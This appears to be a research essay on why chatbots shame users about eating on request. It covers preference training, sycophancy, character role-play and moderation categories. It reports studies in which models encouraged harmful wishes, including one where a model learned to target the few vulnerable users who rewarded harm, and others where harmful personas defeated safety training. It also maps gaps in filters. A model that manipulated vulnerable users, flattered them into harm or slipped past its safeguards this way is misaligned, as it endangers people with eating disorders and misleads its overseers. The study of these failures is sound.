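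That concern can apply to meanspo too, even though meanspo is harsh. A coach that berates someone for eating is still encouraging their eating disorder, and someone who avoids therapists because therapists disagree with them might find such a coach easier to tolerate than a kind doctor.

Accounts from 2026 suggest that the problem is growing, though they concern diet advice and validation rather than meanspo. In Castle Craig's press release *AI tools are reinforcing eating disorder behaviours in vulnerable women*, clinicians at a private clinic report a growing number of women whose harmful behaviour AI tools had reinforced. One describes a significant escalation over six months. The clinic gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the subject. The chatbot its clinician describes is enthusiastic and keeps suggesting new things to try.

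The Wall Street Journal reported similar complaints in July 2026. According to ABP Live's summary, *ChatGPT बन रहा नया डाइट कोच* ("ChatGPT is becoming a new diet coach"), people send chatbots photographs of themselves and ask how to lose weight or gain muscle, or send pictures of their food and ask for a healthier choice. Many of the replies recommended restriction. Omni's *Läkare* ("Doctors"), a Swedish summary, says specialists are increasingly tired of harmful AI advice undermining their work. NPR's *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (2026) gave a similar warning in December.

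The photographs are the closest these accounts come to meanspo. Someone who submits their body or their lunch for assessment is asking to be judged, and could easily ask to be judged harshly. None of these accounts describes a patient making that request of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok or Meta AI. Patients may not be doing it, or they may be too ashamed to tell a therapist. Journalists and clinicians may also be asking only about diet advice.

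Patients' own accounts are even scarcer. In a 2025 field study, 26 patients spent ten days with a chatbot designed for people with eating disorders. Winecoff and Klyman report that participants valued having somewhere to talk without judgment, even though the chatbot sometimes supported dieting or drew their attention to weight. Psychiatric Times adds that none of them questioned its mistakes. These patients had agreed to try a supportive tool, so they don't represent people who go looking for a coach. But their accounts show that some people with eating disorders use a chatbot to get away from criticism, and that they may trust what it tells them.

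Nobody has published figures on how often users ask character platforms or general-purpose chatbots for insults. Analysts and reporters started most of the conversations that Graphika and Futurism describe, so those conversations show what a character will write but not how many people ask for it. The companies that store users' conversations could find out much more easily.

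## How training to please users leads to insults on request

The most likely explanation for why pleasant chatbots supply abuse on request is that training measures which replies people judge to be better, rather than measuring kindness directly. When a message asks for harshness, people may judge the harsh reply better because it does what the message asked. The mathematics of training shows how this could happen, but the evidence that it does happen is indirect. That evidence comes from research on agreement, diet advice and other harmful wishes, and nobody seems to have tested the explanation on meanspo.

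### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Preference training normally begins with a model that can already hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies, then rates replies that the model writes itself.

In the standard method the ratings start as comparisons. A rater reads a user's message and two replies, A and B, and picks the better one. People can't judge every reply a chatbot will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on their choices. It gives each reply a number, called its reward, and developers adjust it until the numbers predict which reply raters choose:

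P(A over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here rA and rB are the two rewards, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3.

Next, developers adjust the chatbot to earn more reward. If reward were the only goal, the chatbot could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so they also penalise it for moving far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal solution to this trade-off:

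new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / beta)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the values are rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Beta sets how closely the chatbot must stay to its starting point, so a smaller beta gives reward more influence. Shapira and colleagues use the inverse of this beta, so their value of 2 corresponds to 0.5 here. Real training only approximates this solution.

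The formula multiplies the model's old probabilities, so it can't produce a reply that the model had no chance of writing before. This offers little protection against meanspo, because models learn from web text that includes it. The reward is in an exponent, so a fairly small preference among raters can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal.

### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, a user asks a chatbot to be harsh about their eating. Before preference training, the chatbot complies 20% of the time and otherwise declines. The raters see an adult asking for bluntness and think a good assistant should oblige. They prefer complying in about 82% of comparisons, which gives it 1.5 more reward than declining.

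With beta at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of complying by e^(1.5/0.5), or about 20. The odds were 1 to 4 and are now about 5 to 1, so the chatbot complies about 83% of the time.

Now suppose that the raters recognise signs of an eating disorder and subtract 2 from the reward for complying. Complying then earns 0.5 less than not complying, so training multiplies its odds by about 0.37. Compliance falls to about 8%, even though raters would still choose the harsh reply in 38% of comparisons with a gap of 0.5.

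| Raters who see the danger | Reward for complying, compared with declining | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | 83% |
| Half | +0.4 | 36% |
| All | −0.5 | 8% |

The middle row pools the choices of both groups. Compliance still rises from 20% to 36%, because the raters who miss the danger favour complying more strongly than the other raters oppose it. With these numbers, keeping compliance at 20% would require about 72% of the judgments to come from raters who see the danger.

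A real chatbot has more than two options. It can decline to insult the user and still talk about what is wrong, or it can be strict about something harmless. Flat refusals may be rare. When Wang and colleagues put their 97 forum questions to three freely available models, only 0.04% of the replies were outright refusals. The questions asked for advice, not abuse, but the result suggests that training mostly affects what kind of help users get, rather than whether they get any.

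### Whether the danger is visible

A rater who sees only one message and two replies may know little about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about the user changes safety ratings of health and financial advice. They collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had another AI model score them for safety from 1 to 7. The replies scored about 5 ("safe") when the judge had no information about the user, but the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user.

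An AI model did the scoring, and the researchers had not systematically checked its scores against human ones, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. They also added personal details that users said they would probably mention to the questions, but this did not close the gap, and someone asking for meanspo may reveal even less than those users would.

Chatbots also respond more safely when the danger is visible. Wang and colleagues attached short user profiles to their forum questions and scored the replies for safety out of 100. Profiles that disclosed an eating disorder raised the scores by 10 to 14 points. The study concerned diet advice and didn't examine how the models had been trained, but the pattern is what one would expect if training had penalised harm mainly where it was obvious.

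Recognising that a reply is dangerous only helps if the person rating it objects to the danger. Companies also train chatbots on feedback from users, who can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A user who wants meanspo may know that they are ill and still give it a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this conjecture.

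Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested something close to it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a version of Llama-3 that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as misuse drugs or turn to violence, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these users.

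The researchers then had only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from descriptions of their backgrounds and gave them the harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Its ability to recognise vulnerable people made it more dangerous to them, because they were the ones rewarding the harm. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop this, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material.

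AI models simulated both the users and their ratings, and no user asks for insults in the conversations that Williams and colleagues describe. But the pattern is very similar to meanspo, because in both cases a small group of users wants something harmful and approves when the chatbot provides it, while the average user sees nothing wrong.

### What flattery and insults have in common

Research on sycophancy began by testing whether chatbots go along with users' false statements. Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause in the rewards used to train chatbots. They took a set of factual questions that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 replies per question that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the replies that accepted the mistake scored higher on average.

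They also had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and more truthful where it favoured correction. Optimising for reward therefore doesn't always produce sycophancy, and on most of these questions the reward favoured the truth. The experiments didn't measure what matters for meanspo, which is whether the reward favours providing or refusing it when someone asks.

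Human raters probably contribute to chatbots' tendency to agree with users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of comparison data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters choose the reply that feels more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief.

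Social sycophancy means affirming a user's actions, outlook or self-image, which is broader than agreeing with them about facts. It can occur even when a chatbot contradicts the user, as when someone confesses to doing wrong and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them.

When a user writes that they are worthless, a factually sycophantic reply would agree, while a socially sycophantic one would reassure them. A user who asks for meanspo has said they want harshness, so the sycophantic reply is to agree. Agreement may also be more satisfying for people who are more comfortable with criticism that fits their view of themselves.

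*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy, defines it as protecting the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person wants others to accept. The test also counts replies that accept the user's framing of a problem, which the eight models tested did in 90% of their replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reused the test, found that human replies accepted the framing about 63% of the time. Someone who asks to be shamed out of eating has framed restriction as the goal and weakness as the obstacle. A chatbot that supplies the insults accepts that framing, so its reply would count as sycophantic even though it attacks the user's face.

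The strongest evidence on social sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The questions came from three sources:

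- 3,027 were ordinary requests for advice.
- 2,000 were Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.
- 6,560 were statements about potentially harmful actions, including self-harm. The models endorsed 47% of the actions, counting only replies that took a clear position.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Afterwards, those who had received the endorsement felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people who received endorsing replies also rated them 9–15% higher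 in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to endorse people's conduct, even though this left them worse at judging it. A chatbot could likewise learn to produce meanspo from users who feel motivated by it and rate it highly that evening, even if it harms them later.

One of the experiments also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but endorsing their actions affected both. This makes it more plausible that a harsh reply could be sycophantic too, although neither style was hostile. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "honest", and a user who has asked for the brutal truth might easily make the same mistake about an insult.

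### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of how this kind of training can go wrong in a commercial product. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

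The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

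OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

Besides flattering people, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Reinforcing negative emotions comes closest to meanspo, because a chatbot that reinforces someone's disgust with themselves pleases them in much the way meanspo does. OpenAI doesn't mention insults or eating disorders, though. It also made several changes at once, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

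### Sympathy, a warning, and then the help

A chatbot can give users what they want without ignoring their distress. In *Adaptive Capitulation* (July 2026), Lee tested Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 with short scripted conversations, each containing three user messages. In the first, the user was in acute distress and asked for help to keep going. In the second, they were hurt that people treated them as past their prime at thirty. In the third, they asked for something they hoped would make others respect them: a luxury item, a famous partner or weight loss. In the weight-loss version, the user was also considering medical treatment.

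Lee ran each conversation 100 times on each model, for a total of 900 runs. Two coders scored the final reply in every run on two yes-or-no questions, and agreed on 97% of the replies. The first question was whether the reply both told the user that what they wanted wouldn't resolve their distress and pointed them towards other sources of self-worth. The second was whether it endorsed what they wanted as a route to status or helped them get it. The answer to both could be yes.

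In the weight-loss conversations, the models differed far more in what they supplied than in what they warned about:

| Model | Replies that redirected the user | Replies that supplied what the user sought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT 5.4 | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

In at least 90 of their 100 replies, GPT and Grok therefore acknowledged the user's pain, explained that a different body wouldn't cure it, and then gave detailed help with changing the user's body. Across all three topics, GPT supplied what the user sought in 91% of conversations and Grok in 99%, while Claude never did.

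Lee calls one version of this "adaptive capitulation", in which a chatbot agrees that the world has treated the user unfairly and uses that agreement to justify helping. Grok's weight-loss reply was the clearest case. It also treated the user's distress as partly excuse-making, a reproach the user hadn't asked for. This was much milder than meanspo, but the user had just described feeling close to death.

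Lee argues that the pattern differs from sycophancy because the chatbot openly disagrees with the user's reasoning before it helps. The distinction is useful for describing replies, but it may matter less in training. A reply that contains both a warning and the requested help could satisfy both a cautious rater and the user, and so earn more reward than a reply with only the warning or only the help. Lee didn't study how the models were trained, so this explanation is a guess. A user who wants meanspo may find the warning easy to skip.

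The study has other limits. Nobody in the scripts asked for insults or mentioned an eating disorder. Lee used one wording for each topic and a setting that minimises random variation, so 100 runs provide much less evidence than 100 different users would. Even then, GPT's answers about the luxury item varied, with both the warning and the help in 60 runs, only the warning in 26, and only the help in 14. Lee doesn't treat Claude's zero as a perfect result, since withholding all practical help assumes that the user's goal has no legitimate side.

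When users don't ask for harshness, the usual danger is that a chatbot will be too accommodating. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had simulated users talk to Replika, a companion app. They judged 15.2% of its replies harmful overall, and 62.5% in a scenario where users with eating disorders described trying to make up for having eaten. Replika harmed these users by kindly going along with them. Its most common emotional tones were curiosity and caring, while anger and disgust each appeared in fewer than 1% of replies. The training explanation still has to show that the same tendency leads to cruelty when a user asks for it.

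### How well the explanation holds up

Most of this research measures agreement or endorsement rather than abuse. Raters may dislike insults more than they want instructions followed, in which case preference training would make meanspo rarer. Companies also reward safety separately from what users like. Graphika's analysts did get abuse from general-purpose chatbots, but this shows only that training failed to prevent it, not that training caused it.

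An earlier stage of training could be responsible. Before raters compare replies, developers train models on examples of good answers, many of which teach the model to follow instructions. If that stage already makes a chatbot insult people on request, preference training may add little. A chatbot may also be cruel because of a persona it has been told to play, whether or not raters would approve of the cruelty.

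*Don't Blame The Preferences* questions whether preferences are to blame even for ordinary sycophancy. It compares models at each published stage of three training programmes. This is the right kind of comparison, but sycophancy is hard to measure in the untrained starting models because only 15–48% of their replies were coherent and addressed the user's situation, compared with more than 90% for most of the later versions.

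Training chatbots never to be harsh would also be wrong. A novelist may want a merciless critique of a chapter, and a job applicant may want to be told that a letter is weak. A reward model that penalised every blunt reply would fail both, and how much harshness companies allow is a matter of policy as well as training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward only where agreement would endorse a false belief, and making it just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the invented example, the equivalent penalty would be 1.5, applied only to harshness that serves an eating disorder. Someone would still have to build a detector that could tell requests for such harshness from requests for harsh but useful criticism.

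As a simple first test, researchers could copy the method that Shapira and colleagues used for factual mistakes. They could write requests for meanspo, pair each with an abusive reply and a caring one, and see which reply public reward models score higher. The scores would show which reply training encourages, but not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

To establish the cause, researchers would need to start with four identical copies of a model that has had no preference training. Raters for the first copy would see only the request and the replies. Raters for the second would also learn that the user had an eating disorder. The third copy would learn from simulated users who reward the abuse they asked for, and the fourth would get no preference training. Every copy would then answer the same new requests, some for meanspo and some for blunt criticism of an essay. Eating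 disorder specialists would judge the replies without knowing which copy wrote them, and no patients would need to take part.

If preference training causes the behaviour, the first and third copies should produce more meanspo than the fourth, and the second should produce less while remaining just as frank about essays. If the fourth copy is as abusive as the others, the cause is the earlier training to follow instructions. The researchers would also have to read the replies, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage harmful wishes often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

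## How playing a character keeps a chatbot cruel

A chatbot playing a character can insult people even if no rater rewarded it for an insult. A model learns from its training text to write like many kinds of people, and giving it a persona leads it to write like one of them. Most research on personas measures how well models play characters or whether they comply with dangerous requests. Very little of it concerns coaches who shame people for eating, so applying it to meanspo requires some inference.

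### From a description to an insult

When someone opens a conversation with a coach persona, the model receives the coach's description before the user's message. If the description portrays someone harsh, the reply is likely to be harsh. Each reply then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. By the tenth reply, that text includes the description and nine examples of the coach being harsh.

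*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, argues that an ordinary chatbot is playing a character too. In this account, a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Good manners are a trait of that assistant, so another character the model plays may lack them.

An example with invented numbers shows how insults could make a character more abusive. Suppose a description fits either a stern but caring coach or an abusive one, and the model gives both readings equal weight. If an insult is four times as likely to come from the abusive coach, the odds of the abusive reading are 4 to 1 after one insult, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three. A message of real concern that was ten times as likely to come from the caring coach would then lower the odds to about 6 to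 1. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but good prediction requires something similar.

A chatbot could play this part without becoming cruel in general. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, as though they had learned to be a malicious character. This didn't happen when the training examples showed users asking for flawed code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. By the same logic, a chatbot that insults users only when asked could stay courteous with everyone else, and tests of its ordinary behaviour would reveal little about how it acts as a coach. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of chatbots' behaviour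 their account explains.

### Why the part is easy to play

Fiction has many drill sergeants and merciless trainers, often in stories where their abuse ends up helping the hero. A model trained on those stories can imitate how such characters talk. Writing from pro-eating-disorder communities supplies the slang, the rules about food and the belief that hunger is an achievement.

Much of that material is public. *A Novel Site-Agnostic Multimodal Deep Learning Model to Identify Pro-Eating Disorder Content* (2023) describes collecting 13,287 posts from Tumblr using a few of the community's tags. An automatic classifier labelled about 82% of them pro-eating-disorder and 16% pro-recovery. Anyone collecting web text at scale could pick up posts like these, but that doesn't show how many any company used or filtered out.

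A model can also learn the outlook behind the slang. Chu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 on tweets from the pro-eating-disorder community and other copies on tweets from five neighbouring communities. They gave each copy a screening questionnaire designed for people, asked each question 50 times and took the most common answer. The pro-eating-disorder copy scored 45.0 for body image concerns, compared with 33.3 for the copy trained on tweets about keto and other diets and 13.3 for the copy trained on tweets opposing eating disorders.

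A model has no body to worry about, so the scores only describe the people it imitates. But a chatbot acting as a coach has to react to whatever the user says about a meal, so it needs a consistent outlook more than slang. This material is probably a tiny part of a commercial model's training data, and the model also learns to write in many other voices.

### How far a model moves from its usual character

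While a model processes text, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, in which researchers can look for patterns that go with a particular trait. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes these patterns as controlling a model's character traits and compares them loosely to parts of the brain. Strengthening a pattern makes the model show more of the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, researchers broke down the pattern for "evil" and found smaller ones inside it, including patterns for insults and psychological manipulation. These smaller patterns also respond to training text that contains insults and manipulation, which suggests that a model playing a cruel character draws on what it learned from cruelty in its training text.

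In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models move from their usual character. They had three freely available models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the internal activity for each character. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the models' normal behaviour to get a line, the "assistant axis". A model's position on this line indicates how much it is behaving like the usual assistant.

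The researchers then had other AI models act as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 rounds on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved them most, and people who tell a coach about food and shame are likely to write such messages.

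A character can be far from the assistant without being cruel. In one of the study's conversations, an isolated user talked about withdrawing from other people, and Qwen responded with devotion, promising to stay forever. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful replies. A coach might even be close to the assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed models without assistant training towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants. A monitor that measured only distance might therefore miss a coach who is calm, methodical and abusive.

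Even so, distance from the assistant character does predict some harm. Lu and colleagues had models answer an unrelated question in character, then sent a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant character, the more often the model complied with the harmful request (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). In another experiment, they stopped the models' internal activity from moving beyond a set limit. Harmful replies to prompts with harmful personas fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse overall on tests of ability. This suggests that the movement causes some of the harm.

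These were mid-sized models, and their stability during coding may not hold in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some moved well away from their usual character, either almost immediately or after dozens of steps. One hardly changed, and even models from the same company differed widely. The study measured changes in how the models described themselves and spoke, which are much milder than abuse.

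### Whether the character locks in

If each reply in character makes the next one more likely, a chatbot playing a coach should become harder to get out of the role as the conversation goes on. The evidence for this is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They concluded that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on its previous position.

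In one of their conversations, Qwen played a criminal who sold information and answered one unethical question after another. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and the model moved back towards its usual character. When the user next made a harmful request, the model refused in half of the repeated runs.

Chatbots can also slip out of character on their own. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research in which models gradually stopped following their assigned roles, in one case within eight rounds, possibly because the role description becomes a shrinking share of the conversation and so has less influence. The model then returns to its default manner, which for most chatbots is polite.

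A chatbot playing a harsh coach might soften over an evening if only its character description kept it harsh. But a user who wants meanspo keeps confessing lapses and treating the chatbot as a coach, and can complain when it turns kind. The user probably does more than the model to keep the character going. If so, a change of subject could also weaken the character, at least until the user returned to food.

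### What role-play does to safety

Harmful personas can greatly weaken a model's safety training. Lu and colleagues tested three models on a set of dangerous questions. Without a persona, the models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of the questions, compared with 65–89% when they were given harmful personas. Those personas came from a collection designed to defeat safety training, so an ordinary fictional character would have much less effect.

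Training a model for role-play can weaken its safety even when nobody intends it to. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of a small Llama-3 model, each to play a different character. On average, the copies refused 75% of harmful requests, while the original refused 98%. Copies that played more villainous characters lost more safety.

The loss isn't inevitable. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used ten characters and three models, and compared ordinary role-play training with a method that held the model close to its original behaviour on the riskier training examples. The two methods produced similar role-play scores, but the second preserved more refusals:

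| Model | Refusals before role-play training | After ordinary training | After the safer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 | 99% | 88% | 98% |
| Gemma-2 | 99% | 93% | 96% |

Other studies suggest that models struggle to play immoral characters. For *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), researchers at Tencent and Sun Yat-Sen University had leading models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains. The performances became less convincing as the characters became less moral, and models with strong safety training played villains especially poorly. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) reports that an automatic safety filter flagged only 0.2–0.3% of the lines that two models wrote for immoral characters, and less than 0.7% after the researchers made the characters' personalities stronger.

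These results make it less likely that a persona alone turns a chatbot dangerous, but they are weaker evidence about meanspo. Shaming someone about lunch is much easier to act out than the scheming and deception a convincing villain requires. The filter also checked lines from simulated stories, where an insult is aimed at another character rather than a user who may be ill. People who write coach personas don't usually present them as villains. The coach claims to be helping, which is close to what the model's training already encourages.

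### Simulations based on real cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) compared a model made for role-play with three general-purpose ones. It began with 18 reported cases in which chatbots had contributed to serious psychological harm, three for each of six problems, including anorexia. One anorexia case involved the weight-loss coaches on Character.AI.

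GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done in each case and what happened to the person. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, making 2,160 scenarios. For every scenario it also wrote a series of user messages that followed the illness from early signs to a severe condition. The researchers sent the same messages to GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale, a model adapted by a member of the public and often used for companions and role-play. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply improved the person's situation, worsened it or did neither.

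It rated 51,693 replies as harmful, about 37% of those it judged. The researchers grouped the harmful replies by similarity, and one group contained 4,583 replies that promoted harmful control over food, for instance by celebrating a skipped meal. Euryale produced 58.1% of the replies in that group.

All four models answered the same messages, so Euryale wrote about a quarter of all replies, but its share of this group was more than twice that. However, it also wrote 40.6% of the harmful replies across all subjects, so much of the excess is because Euryale was less safe in general. A second, smaller group of 1,952 replies also encouraged disordered eating, often by presenting fasting as healthy. GPT-5 wrote 31.7% of that group, and the published figures imply that Euryale wrote about 27%. Euryale's share of the two groups combined was 48.7%, only moderately above its share of harmful replies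 overall.

Rates are easier to interpret than shares. In a set of 370 scenarios that were mostly about anorexia, the models differed widely:

| Model | Replies that improved the situation | Replies that made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 9.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 81.0% | 18.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.8% | 26.7% |
| Euryale | 32.7% | 54.6% |

Euryale clearly did worst, but the study can't show that role-play training was the reason. It didn't test the model Euryale was made from, which would have been the natural comparison. It also used no personas or system prompts, so it measured how a role-play model behaves when it isn't playing a character. The harmful replies about food mostly praised or encouraged restriction, and the simulated users weren't asking for insults.

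The grading has weaknesses too. GPT-5-mini was given a description of each scenario, including the expected harm, but not the earlier conversation. It may also have been biased towards GPT-5, which comes from the same company, although that would not explain why Euryale did so much worse than Gemma and Llama.

### What longer conversations and memory add

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companion characters in conversations of one, three, five and seven rounds. Another model played the user and pressed for a particular kind of harm, such as verbal abuse, control or manipulation. Eating disorders were not a separate category. On average, the harmful behaviour appeared in 9.8% of one-round conversations and 28.1% of seven-round ones. The rate for the safest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose from 1.2% to 5.4%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 23% to 58%.

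Longer conversations were riskier, but they also gave the models more chances to fail. If every reply independently carried the 9.8% risk of a one-round conversation, about half of the seven-round conversations would contain a failure. The actual figure was much lower, so the increase doesn't show that one harmful reply leads to another. In seven-round conversations, 84% of the failures first appeared after the opening reply, so a single question is a poor test of a companion.

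In the simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, by contrast, the general-purpose models mostly did better as conversations continued. GPT-5's replies improved the situation 76% of the time at the first stage of illness and 93% at the fourth, while Euryale's stayed at about 26%. The simulated users in that study became more obviously ill, which gave the models clearer warnings, while those in the study by Liao and colleagues kept pushing for harm. How the user's messages change may matter more than how long the conversation lasts. Someone using a chatbot as a coach could show more signs of illness while also asking for harsher treatment.

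Stored memory could let a chatbot keep playing a cruel coach from one conversation to the next. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, where the model treats them like any other text. Notes that record a user's target, past lapses and liking for harshness would let the model resume the character without the user describing it again, and would give it more personal material to use. This is conjecture, because none of these studies measured how memory affects abuse. The nearest evidence is from *ContextEcho*, in which the model didn't reliably return to its usual character after the software replaced the earlier part of a long coding session with a summary.

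Juneja and Lomidze gave each simulated user's Replika account 40 exchanges of friendly history before raising any risky subject, because companion apps often behave differently with new users. Replika's replies to the simulated users with eating disorders were harmful 26.6% of the time, the highest rate for any group. The researchers didn't repeat the test on new accounts, so it is unknown how much the history contributed.

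Memory might also make a chatbot safer. Wang and colleagues got safer diet advice when a profile disclosed an eating disorder, and a saved diagnosis could have the same effect in a conversation where the user didn't mention it. This would only help users who have been diagnosed.

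## Why safety filters miss these conversations

Even when training and a persona make an abusive reply likely, a company has several chances to stop it. The model can refuse. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories, can check the user's message before the model answers or the reply before the user sees it. On platforms where people publish their own characters, staff or software can also review the characters.

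Safeguards differ in how much of a conversation they receive. The model receives the conversation so far, including any persona, and refuses requests that resemble those its developers trained it to decline. A classifier may receive much less. Meta's Llama Guard, a language model built to classify content, labels part of a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and adds codes for any categories the text violates. It can check both user messages and chatbot replies, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. The version that Mozilla.ai documents in *Llama Guard* takes one user message and, optionally, the reply to it. A classifier used this way would judge an insult without the earlier messages about three weeks of missed meals.

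Someone reviewing public characters can read a character's description but may never see its conversations. A description that promises discipline and support may not break any rule. Futurism found two coaches on Character.AI, which removed them only after reporters asked about them. Such a review also misses any coach that a user sets up inside an ordinary chatbot.

### Where requested insults fit

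A classifier can assign only the categories its developers gave it. Meanspo could count as harassment because it is abusive, or as self-harm because it encourages an eating disorder, but neither category covers all of it.

People usually think of harassment as unwanted, and a moderator who shares this view might allow abuse that the user requested. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* defines harassment more broadly, as content that expresses, incites or promotes harassing language "towards any target". The definition doesn't mention consent, so read literally it covers insults to a willing user, and perhaps the request for them too. But it doesn't show how the classifier treats role-play in practice. A service with many fictional villains might also choose to ignore harassment warnings because its characters insult people routinely.

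OpenAI has three self-harm categories, which cover encouragement, instructions and a speaker's own intentions. Their definitions name eating disorders alongside suicide and cutting. A chatbot message ordering someone to starve would clearly qualify, but one that only mocks their body doesn't mention any act of self-harm.

Llama Guard has a wider gap. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 3, and none is called harassment. The nearest is hate, which NVIDIA's description of Llama Guard 4 limits to demeaning people for characteristics such as race, religion, disability or serious disease. Body size isn't on the list, so mocking someone's weight would not count as hate, though mocking them for having anorexia might. The self-harm category is more useful here because it covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse disordered eating, whether or not the user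 has a diagnosis.

Read literally, the two sets of definitions would sort the parts of a meanspo conversation roughly like this:

| Text | OpenAI | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot orders severe restriction | Self-harm | Self-harm |
| The chatbot insults the user's body without mentioning food | Harassment | No clear match |
| The chatbot gently agrees that the user is a failure | No clear match | No clear match |
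| The user asks for strictness and mentions no illness | No clear match | No clear match |

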